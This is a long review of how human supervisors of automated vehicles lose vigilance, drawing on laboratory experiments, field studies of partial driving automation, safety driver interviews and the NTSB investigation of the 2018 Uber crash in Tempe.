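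In a further experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks. With only the automated system to watch, people detected its failures very efficiently, and variations in its reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having something else to do. The result is compatible with Mackworth's, because a double step of a pointer is over in an instant and the engine faults were far more frequent. If a test car goes from two people to one and the safety driver takes over the second person's job of logging the software's odd behaviour, the driver moves from the condition in which people monitored well towards the one in which they monitored badly.

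Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also examined automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an aid gave no warning, or act wrongly because it gave a false one. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A second crew member is therefore not a fully independent safeguard, because both people may be trusting the same aid.

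People may not notice that they have stopped watching well. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a Macquarie University experiment in which participants covered about six kilometres in a driving simulator, with and without automation. Under automation, they rated their awareness of the situation higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Safety drivers who tell a manager they feel alert may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

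### Fan-out: an estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle

Moving supervisors off site makes it possible to give each of them several vehicles. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study how people work with robots, proposed a simple estimate in 2003 of how many robots one person can manage, which they called fan-out:

vehicles per operator ≈ (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it running acceptably again. If a car can be left for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can look after nine other cars in the meantime. Fan-out, the number of cars one operator can handle, is therefore 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or 10.

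Fan-out estimates based on measured times can be very large. In *Teleoperation system for multiple robots with intuitive hand recognition interface*, researchers had 11 operators direct three robots to three objectives. One operator spent about 21 of 221 seconds interacting with the system when the robots navigated for themselves, compared with 435 of 465 seconds when steering them manually. With the robots navigating for themselves, each took about seven seconds of the operator's time, which gives a fan-out of more than 30.

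That answer leaves out the time an operator needs, on turning to a new vehicle, to work out where it is and why it has stopped. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz therefore counted this time, as well as the time spent intervening, when judging whether one operator could control several vehicles. If the operator in the invented case needs 20 seconds to understand each new scene, an interaction takes 80 seconds instead of 60, and fan-out falls from 10 to 7 whole cars.

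The formula also assumes that cars need help one after another, never two at once. If the requests and the time each one takes vary at random around the same averages, queueing theory gives these results for one operator working alone:

| Cars | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 23 seconds |
| 5 | 59% | 58 seconds |
| 7 | 77% | 1 minute 50 seconds |
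| 10 | 93% | 4 minutes |

To keep the average wait under 30 seconds, a company could give this operator at most three cars, and the operator would be idle for almost two-thirds of the shift. Pooling several operators across a large fleet would shorten the waits and cut some of that idle time.

While an operator helps one car, the others go unwatched unless someone else takes over the monitoring. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 participants guided automated vehicles past road works, with up to four requests at once. The paper cites earlier researchers who asked how many extra people a fleet of *N* vehicles needs when an operator takes one over. Their upper limit was *N* − 1, one for each remaining vehicle. A company that relies on continuous monitoring can therefore lose it for most of its cars whenever one needs a driver.

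### Experiments with several vehicles

Published estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, attributed much of the disagreement to experiments that mixed watching with helping, because helping can take seconds or minutes depending on the task. To separate the two, they had 24 participants watch video from simulated cars driving around Coventry, England, and decide only whether to pass a car to another operator. Each participant did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine cars.

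Participants monitored best with five to seven cars, and their situational awareness was highest with five. With three, they tended to micro-manage, passing on cars that did not need help. Fewer cars per person is therefore not always better, which makes it hard to treat every increase as drift. The evidence on nine cars is less clear. The researchers reported that participants could handle short surges to nine without a significant loss of performance, but the press release, Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports a considerable drop. The researchers' own account deserves more weight. The release also gives an average response time of 13 seconds, which is fast enough to help a stuck car but too slow to stop one that is about to hit somebody.

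The best number of cars per person probably depends on how often the cars need help. Each simulated car presented a situation designed to prompt a call about once every ten minutes, so someone watching five cars met one every two minutes. If a real car needed help once in ten hours, five cars would produce one call every two hours. Matching the pace of the experiment would take 300 cars, and nobody can watch 300 video feeds. The finding of five therefore applies to a busy control room, and a company can't simply adopt it as a staffing rule.

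In a second paper on the experiment, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), Bogg and Birrell examined what led participants to act. Each car's video had a coloured border and a text message explaining why the car had stopped. Participants provided help 92% of the time when the message requested it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. Most of these decisions may have been correct, but they show that participants relied heavily on the car's messages. People who do this would be a weak safeguard against software that misinterprets a situation and does not report a problem.

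The border normally turned amber once a car had stood still for ten seconds, to draw the participant's attention. In the last event for one car in each trial, the researchers left the amber out. They expected people to miss more cars in trouble, but people intervened more often, both for cars that needed help and for cars that did not. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border reassured participants that the system had detected the delay. They recommend confirming when a car is behaving as expected and giving no signal when the software is uncertain. This works only if the software can distinguish the two cases. The finding needs to be replicated, because events without the amber border always came at the end and each participant saw only four of them. If the result holds, a company could reduce interventions, including necessary ones, by changing a colour on a screen.

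Other experimenters have found lower limits. In *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, Shoffner and Feng (2024) found that people detected automation failures about as accurately with two simulated vehicles as with one, but with a higher workload. Accuracy alone can therefore mislead, since people can keep it steady for a while by working harder. Jing Feng, a psychologist who co-wrote the paper, later said that operators monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. She said this in NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026) without naming the study behind it, so it is weaker evidence than the Coventry experiment. Her claim may still be compatible with the Coventry result, because spotting a driving failure as it develops is harder than noticing that a car has stopped.

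Feng and her co-authors propose that remote operators watch more closely and get more information, so that they can anticipate trouble instead of waiting for a prompt. Nobody has yet tested their system with operators supervising several vehicles. The system would also use up the attention that companies save by having one person answer requests from many cars.

### Time on watch and time to act

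The most systematic recent experiment on these causes concerns ships. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated vessels from a remote station. The researchers varied five things:

- the number of vessels, one or three
- the time spent passively watching beforehand, 5 or 30 minutes
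- the time available to deal with the emergency, 20 or 60 seconds
- whether a decision aid was available
- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer

Each participant dealt with one emergency that the automation detected and handed over, and then another that they had to notice themselves.

People performed worse with three vessels, with less time to act, and without the decision aid. Neither gamers nor navigators had an overall advantage. A longer watch affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. That watch lasted only 30 minutes, equal to the first quarter of Mackworth's test, when his volunteers missed least, so the result is weak evidence against a vigilance decrement over a full shift.

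The design also makes it hard to see how the causes combine. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, and the experiment had 32 participants. It could estimate the average effect of adding vessels, but it had little statistical power to show whether extra vessels do more harm after a long watch. Such combinations matter because commercial pressure can change several of these conditions in the same quarter.

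Newcastle University (2024) reported that remote drivers who had disengaged from the task took 4.2 seconds longer than attentive ones to make critical decisions when they had to step in. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 56 metres in that extra time. This delay is a strong reason not to rely on remote drivers in emergencies unless the car can first stop safely by itself.

### Pay, deadlines and penalties

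None of these experiments varied people's pay, whether a deadline was approaching or how many vehicles a manager expected them to process. The 20-second limit in the ship experiment was time pressure from an emergency, whereas a launch date can influence a supervisor for months before any emergency. The experiments therefore support the claim that long watches, steady automation and extra tasks weaken supervision. They do not show whether commercial pressure also changes how people watch, which is the link experimenters most need to test.

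Pressure to avoid needless interventions can be expected to make supervisors intervene less often. Let *p* be the probability, in the supervisor's judgment, that a vehicle is in danger, *L* the supervisor's loss from missing a real danger, and *C* the loss from intervening needlessly. Intervening is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). If missing a danger is 99 times as bad for the supervisor as intervening needlessly, the supervisor should intervene when the chance of danger is above 1%. If a bonus scheme or an irritated boss makes needless interventions four times as bad for the supervisor, the threshold rises to almost 4%. The supervisor now leaves alone a vehicle with a 2% chance of being in danger, even though their ability to detect danger hasn't changed.

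A Norwegian contract for planned automated ferries between Lavik and Oppedal could create such an incentive. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* (April 2026), crews must log every manual override, and operators may face penalties of up to 240 million Norwegian kroner if they miss automation targets. From 2027, at least 10% of departures and five consecutive days must run without human intervention. By 2034, this rises to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days.

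Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a safety researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, expects crews to act when danger is clear, but he worries that sanctions may make them more reluctant to take control when the situation is uncertain. His colleague Ole Andreas Alsos adds that people who rarely take over lose the skill to do it. Both are giving informed opinions, and neither has measured hesitation under this contract. But their concerns are consistent with the arithmetic above, and the contract's rising targets make them unusually easy to study.

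An experimenter could test the effect by showing two groups of trained operators the same recorded voyages or drives. One group would receive flat pay, and the other would lose part of a bonus for each intervention. Eye tracking would show whether the second group looked less, and the timing of interventions would show whether they saw the danger and waited. The distinction matters because breaks may help operators who have stopped looking but won't help those who see a problem and fear the penalty for intervening.

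### How far the results carry to the road

Automation fails far more often in these experiments than on the road. Even the better of the two constant systems in the 1993 experiment missed a fault every five minutes on average. A participant who has just seen a failure has good reason to watch for another, while a safety driver may go weeks without needing to act. The Coventry trials lasted 15 minutes each and Mackworth's watch two hours, so neither could show habits that form over weeks or months. For both reasons, laboratory results probably understate how far attention falls in a reliable prototype.

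Other differences could make the effects stronger or weaker on the road than in the laboratory. Volunteers do not fear for their jobs, and nobody dies if they miss a signal. Fear of a crash might keep a real safety driver more alert, although the radar observers had lives at stake and still missed submarines. Fear of the boss might make the driver slower to intervene. The experiments are therefore more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size, and it would be unwise to use a miss rate from one of them in a safety case.

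An experiment with realistically rare failures would require many hours of watching. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of failures that people miss, with the usual statistical standards and independent events, an experimenter needs about 430 failures in each of two groups. At one failure per eight-hour shift, that takes about 860 shifts. In a test programme, 100 safety drivers work that many shifts in about two weeks.

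## Studies of drivers and test operators over weeks and months

Laboratory sessions are too short for habits to form, so researchers have lent volunteers cars with cabin cameras and let them drive as usual for a month. The cars have partial automation (SAE Level 2), which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A volunteer commuting in one has much the same task as a safety driver, but nobody pays them, sets their shifts or needs the car finished by a deadline. An employer's commercial pressure therefore cannot explain any drop in their attention.

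### A month with a car that steers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, ran a series of these trials with MIT. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system keeps it in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers recorded how often drivers handled a phone or other electronics, or took both hands off the wheel.

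IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers at first showed signs of disengagement about as often with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show those signs when using it as they had been at the start. With adaptive cruise control alone, which controls speed but not steering, drivers showed signs of disengagement about as often as in manual driving, or less often.

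In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed those ten drivers as group A and added two new groups, bringing the total to 29 drivers. This time they measured how long drivers spent on any distraction that needs both the eyes and the hands, including eating and grooming as well as using phones and touchscreens. They counted only driving on limited-access roads at more than 25 miles per hour.

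| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Time distracted | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Time distracted | Time distracted in manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 | 5.7% | 1.0 | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 | 7.4% | 0.6 | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 | 31.8% | 7.9 | 33.7% | 18.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were distracted for 12 to 13% of their manual driving and less than that with Pilot Assist. By the last two weeks, they were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. This looks like trust growing with experience, but it is based on very little driving. Group B's distraction figure of 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes out of 36, so one driver's long meal could account for much of it. Reagan and colleagues estimated that the odds of distraction in group B rose about fourfold, with a 95% confidence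 interval from 1.2 to nearly 16. In group A, the interval for the same measure just included no change.

All three groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second half of the month. If the most cautious drivers gave it up, average distraction would rise even though nobody had become less attentive.

Group C, which supplied most of the data, hardly changed, because its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the beginning. They drove more than twice as many hours as either other group, and their cars had newer software. Their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B had heard mainly about its proper use and its limits. In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that people who often drive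 where the system works well may adapt to it sooner. The trial cannot separate that explanation from the training. If the training did matter, a company that praises its prototype to new safety drivers may lose the first fortnight in which they would otherwise have been careful.

A month of commuting also involves much less exposure than a month of full-time test driving. Each driver in group C had about eight hours of recorded highway driving over the four weeks, which a full-time safety driver can match in a day or two. These trials therefore show how people change during what would be a professional's first week, and provide little evidence about the tenth month.

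Not every researcher found that drivers relax. McDonnell and colleagues, whose results Reagan and colleagues discuss, tested drivers before and after six weeks with partially automated cars. After the six weeks, workload was higher with the automation on than in manual driving, and had fallen since the first test only on simple stretches of interstate. Drivers who find a system hard to supervise have less attention to spare for other activities, so how much they relax may depend as much on the road as on how long they have used the system.

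### Learning how long a warning takes

Carmakers know that drivers stop paying attention, so most partially automated cars remind them to watch the road. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people adapted to the reminders in a Tesla Model 3 over a month. None had used partial automation before, and 12 were men. They drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot switched on.

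Autopilot's first reminder is a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver does not respond, it adds sounds. Eventually it slows the car and locks the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip. The researchers estimated how often reminders occurred in each week:

| Week | First reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts, total |
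|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Escalated reminders fell by 64%, while reminders that stopped at the flashing light rose by 26%. Drivers had learned roughly how long they could ignore a reminder before it escalated. The lockout figures deserve less weight because one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts.

The 26% rise probably understates the increase in hands-off driving. Autopilot detected hands by the turning force on the wheel, so it often sent a reminder to someone whose hand was resting there. In week 1, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the reminder episodes. By week 4, that share was 43%. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares imply that reminders that began with both hands off rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles. This estimate is rough because the video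 did not show the driver's hands in every episode.

Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel after a reminder in both the first week and the last. But when they let go again, they did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1. In 14% of cases they instead silenced the reminder by turning a scroll button on the wheel, and in 3% they nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

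Whether this shift from long lapses to short ones makes driving safer depends on how quickly a lapse becomes dangerous. Suppose a driver can look away for three seconds and still react in time. A four-second lapse then contains one dangerous second, and a 20-second lapse contains 17. Ten of the short lapses would be less dangerous than one long one, despite adding up to twice as much inattention, but more than 17 would be more dangerous. The drivers in this study had about 25 extra first reminders for every escalated one they avoided, so the shift would have made driving more dangerous if first reminders marked short lapses and escalated ones marked long lapses. These data cannot show whether it did, because a reminder does not mean that the driver was looking away, and the researchers examined only the seconds around each reminder.

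The result could mislead a company that monitors its safety drivers with a similar system. A manager who tracked only escalated warnings would see a 64% improvement in a month and might decide that drivers could handle longer shifts.

### Why one large study found vigilant drivers

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, was much more reassuring. It reported that drivers travelled 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot and remained vigilant while using it. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified about 8,700 "tricky situations", meaning ones that could have led to a crash. They then judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or reacted in time.

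According to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated 90.6% of the tricky situations and responded promptly to another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and the researchers recorded no slow or missed responses.

The researchers found no misses in thousands of situations, but they drew those situations from moments when Autopilot disengaged. In most of the tricky ones, the driver had evidently seen the trouble coming and taken over. If a driver missed a hazard and the car coped, or another driver got out of the way, Autopilot stayed on and the episode did not enter the sample. The data also included no crashes. The study is therefore good evidence that drivers who take over usually do so in time, but much weaker evidence about how often drivers fail to notice that they should take over.

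The MIT researchers also measured "functional vigilance", a driver's ability to spot critical signals and to choose when to take the wheel, rather than distraction. Someone who eats on an empty motorway and puts the food down before a busy junction would count as vigilant by this measure and distracted by IIHS's. InsideEVs reported on a later study that tracked drivers' eyes around the time they switched Autopilot off, in 290 instances. With Autopilot active, drivers looked away from the road more and made fewer glances related to driving, so a driver who takes over promptly may still have watched the road less beforehand.

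The studies also used different kinds of drivers. IIHS recruited Boston-area commuters who were mostly new to such systems. The MIT project included Tesla owners recruited through flyers, social networks and online forums, along with borrowers whose driving and criminal records it had checked. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer argued that owners from enthusiast forums might drive carefully on camera to make Tesla look good. He had no evidence that anyone did so, and he admits that he had a grievance because Fridman had blocked him on Twitter. But the sample was far from random, and he is right that it cannot represent all Autopilot users.

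The most useful clue is that drivers met a tricky situation about once every 13 miles on Autopilot, based on the mileage Rei gives. People learn to keep watching a system that causes trouble several times an hour, much as they did with inconsistent automation in the laboratory. The MIT researchers themselves thought Autopilot's imperfections might have helped keep drivers alert. Their finding may therefore be correct for the 2019 software but not apply to a car that drives 10,000 miles between mistakes.

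Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. This fits a gradual loss of vigilance, but experienced users probably also drive most of the miles. To show that experience makes people less safe, Tesla would have to publish crash rates per mile for new and experienced users on similar roads.

### Google's commuters

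Google had already asked ordinary people to supervise a far more capable car. In autumn 2012, it lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside its self-driving car project for the freeway part of their commutes. The project's monthly report for October 2015 describes the trial. The volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and knew that a camera was filming them. One still turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

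John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, gave reporters a starker account in October 2017. He showed them footage, which Waymo dated to 2013, of employees putting on make-up, using their phones and falling asleep. The two accounts are consistent if the trial ran from late 2012 into 2013. In both, Google gave up on cars that would need their owners to take over and worked instead on cars that would not.

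The trial is of little use as a measurement, because neither account gives the number of volunteers or how often they were inattentive, and both came from a company that by then wanted to persuade the public to accept fully driverless cars. Google's decision to give up a product it could have sold years earlier is better evidence than the anecdotes, because a company is unlikely to do that over one inattentive volunteer.

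Google continued to use trained employees as safety drivers in its test vehicles, so it had not concluded that nobody can supervise an automated car. That choice rests on the assumption that selection, training and pay can keep professionals attentive, even though commuters who signed a promise to stay attentive had failed to do so.

### What safety drivers say about their work

*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account from professionals. It draws on interviews with 26 safety drivers in China, held between March and July 2022. The drivers came from eight companies and had between six months and five and a half years of experience in the job. Nine had left their jobs. The researchers recruited them through professional groups, social platforms and personal contacts, and sought out women and people from different companies. A sample recruited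 this way can reveal a wide range of practices, but not how common each one is.

Twenty-four of the 26 drivers said that supervising an automated car took much more attention than driving. Few said that their attention faded, and some felt it sharpen as a drive went on. The laboratory experiments would predict the opposite, and the working conditions may explain part of the difference. The drivers took regular breaks and usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. They worked on city streets, where something was always happening, and a mistake could injure them.

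The drivers also had reason to give reassuring answers. Their employers expected them to keep watching the road while the car drove, so admitting a lapse would have meant admitting negligence. Chu and colleagues acknowledged that this might have kept some of them from speaking openly. Even a frank driver may be wrong, because people using automation can feel more aware while reacting later. The interviews are good evidence that the work feels demanding, but only a camera could show where the drivers were looking.

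The drivers could speak with more authority about their employers' instructions. Some companies wanted them to hold back from intervening. One driver said his company asked drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers", because an engineer learns nothing about a fault if the driver intervenes before it develops. At another company, a manager told drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong and never to test the car's limits. Safety margins could therefore differ considerably between drivers with the same job title.

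Asking for later takeovers can be reasonable, since the purpose of a test is to find faults. It becomes drift if nobody has worked out how much risk the delay adds, and the interviews do not show whether anyone had. Most of the drivers followed company guidance on takeovers in calm conditions but said they would ignore it in an emergency. Their willingness to ignore it offers less protection than it seems to, because a driver who has waited to see what the car will do has less time left when the emergency starts.

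Other pressures pushed the drivers towards caution. Companies commonly judged them on miles driven, hours worked and accidents, and gave most weight to accidents. Eight drivers said that they could be punished or dismissed after one. That threat must have mattered, since many had few other ways to earn a living. It gives drivers a reason to take over early, but also a reason not to report a near miss that nobody else saw. Judging drivers on mileage rewards them for staying on the road. Which incentive is strongest is likely to vary between companies, so employers may not always make supervisors slower to act.

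### Other shifts and other employers

Not all test drivers work an hour at a time with regular breaks. The Drive relayed a *Business Insider* report on Project Rodeo, a team of Tesla test drivers whose job was to push the company's driver-assistance software to its limits. They let the car come as close as possible to a collision before they intervened. One former member described running on adrenaline for an entire eight-hour shift. This driver was evidently not bored, but eight hours of alarm may be just as tiring as boredom. Such reports rely on people who are willing to talk, often former employees with a complaint, so they can establish that a practice existed but not that it was typical.

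Companies prefer to talk about training. In FreightWaves' *More than babysitters*, Waymo said that its truck safety drivers attended a defensive-driving course at a racing school and had to pass manual driving tests before starting work. The Chinese companies also set strict exams, and one driver recalled that about half of his group had failed. These exams select people who can handle a vehicle, but they don't test whether those people will still watch it closely after several months of rarely having to intervene.

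The Chinese drivers received little formal training after their novice period. Each software update could change how the car behaved, but engineers usually gave only a rough idea of the new version and could not say when it might go wrong, so drivers found out on public roads. One driver said he knew from training that the radar often missed low objects, but the lesson only stuck after an obstacle startled him. A safety driver's knowledge of the car can therefore go out of date as the company improves the software, even if no one cuts the training budget.

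There is less evidence about operators who do not sit in the driver's seat. TaskUs interviewed operators who go out to vehicles when the software cannot handle a situation, and reported that they felt both pride and pressure. As a seller of outsourced labour, TaskUs is not a neutral judge of how its industry treats workers. Its study also left out operators who work from control centres, so the interviews cannot show whether remote assistants have quotas for the requests they handle, or whether managers complain when they take too long over one.

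### When nobody answers a report

Safety drivers also report the problems they notice, and the interviews in China show that they can become discouraged when those problems aren't fixed. One driver described feeling satisfied when engineers fixed a fault a few days after he reported it. Another had reported the same problem at the same intersection several times, but the car still went wrong whenever it approached. He had come to feel that the company did not want to give him much attention.

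He did not say in the interview that he had stopped reporting. Theories of drift predict that he eventually would, but a single interview cannot test that prediction. The company could test it, because its cars recorded every takeover. If drivers kept taking over at that intersection after they stopped reporting it, the fault was still there.

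## Accident investigation: the Uber test crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The NTSB reconstructed the drive from the car's sensor data, a cabin camera and Vasquez's phone records, and then examined how Uber's self-driving unit ran its tests. Investigators compared what the safety driver was doing with what the car had detected and what the company knew, which nobody does after most drives.

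### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
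| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no known direction. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this, because its instructors used motorised dummies to prepare safety drivers for jaywalkers.

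The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but she received no alert when it began. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could not avoid a crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid.

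Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, because Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking 1.2 seconds before impact, under that limit, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. If the car had instantly braked as hard as police found it could on that road, it might have stopped just within the remaining 70 feet or so.

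Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked back up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards. Even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg at first, because the car was still coming out of a bend. When the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was visible about 243 feet ahead. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin responding.

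The main doubt about this estimate is whether a driver would have noticed the pedestrian in the dark. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That shows the street lighting was adequate, but the officer knew where to look and had plenty of time.

### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo later simulated the crash with them switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. In 17 of them, braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have made Vasquez look up sooner.

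Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system could also respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about how fast the car was going. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system would therefore probably have at least softened the impact, although the 17 in 20 figure is less certain.

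Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for switching the system off. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems. The problems were therefore solvable, though Uber may not have known before the crash how much work that would take.

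### From two operators to one

Uber relied heavily on its crews because Volvo's automatic braking was off and the braking by Uber's own software was restricted. When Vasquez joined in June 2017, each test car carried two people, and she began training for the second operator's job, which was to record events on a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs during September and October, and called the change an operational decision that allowed it to run more test vehicles. It had fitted a tablet to the dashboard so that the safety driver could record events with one or two touches. Vasquez began training to work alone on 25 October. In November, Uber stopped carrying passengers in the test cars.

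The NTSB accepted that the tablet made recording simpler, but concluded that the remaining operator had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. Recording did not distract Vasquez in the moments before the crash, because she had last used the tablet about 19 minutes earlier. A second operator might have spotted Herzberg, or their presence might have discouraged Vasquez from watching television. Nobody can prove that this would have prevented the crash, and laboratory research suggests that two people can become complacent together, but a second operator would have had 39 minutes on public roads to notice what Vasquez was doing.

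Removing the second operator probably weakened Uber's other checks on its operators. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and managers usually reviewed the cabin video only after someone reported a possible violation. Once operators worked alone, they had no colleague in the car to report them.

### What the cabin cameras could have shown

Before leaving the garage, Vasquez put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. Records from a video-streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash happened one loop later. At the speed limit, a car covers about a third of a mile in that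 time. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

Vasquez had driven this 11-mile loop 73 times in autonomous mode. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based partly on professionalism. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed video of her, so the award is little evidence of how well she watched the road. It is also unclear whether her attention had declined over those months or she had used her phone from the start, which a few minutes of video from each month could have helped to establish.

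Managers knew that some operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 had broken the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber's policy classed using a phone while operating a vehicle as a critical violation, punishable by dismissal, so half apparently received a lighter penalty than the policy required. Some may have had an excuse, such as using the phone in a parked car, but the NTSB gives no details of individual cases.

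Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so it could not calculate a rate from the 18 violations. Managers might have found them in 50 videos or in 5,000. They had no good way to tell whether phone use rose after operators began to work alone. Regular checks would have needed only about one full-time employee, since watching ten minutes of video a week for each of the 254 operators in Tempe would have taken about 42 hours.

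Managers did not consistently apply other safety rules either. Uber's policy required drug tests before employment, at random during it and after a crash, but Vasquez had never taken one, and nobody tested her after this crash. At the time, Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

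### Deadlines and warnings in the press

The NTSB's findings include no launch date or budget. Evidence of schedule pressure comes from journalists, mainly at the *New York Times*, whose reporting other outlets repeated. Morris (2018) wrote in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber planned to launch a robotaxi service in Arizona by December, and that it had moved to one operator per vehicle despite some employees' safety concerns. If that is right, managers had heard objections roughly five months before the crash.

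Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to visit the Arizona operation in April. Boing Boing (2018) quoted the newspaper's report that he had considered closing the self-driving unit and that the Arizona team saw his visit as a critical chance to show progress. They wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. The visit gave the team a reason to present the car as more capable than it was, but there is no evidence that anyone told Vasquez to intervene less. She was not watching the road, so reluctance to intervene cannot explain why she failed to brake.

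The car still needed frequent human intervention. According to 12News, the newspaper found that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but these differences probably do not explain such a large gap.

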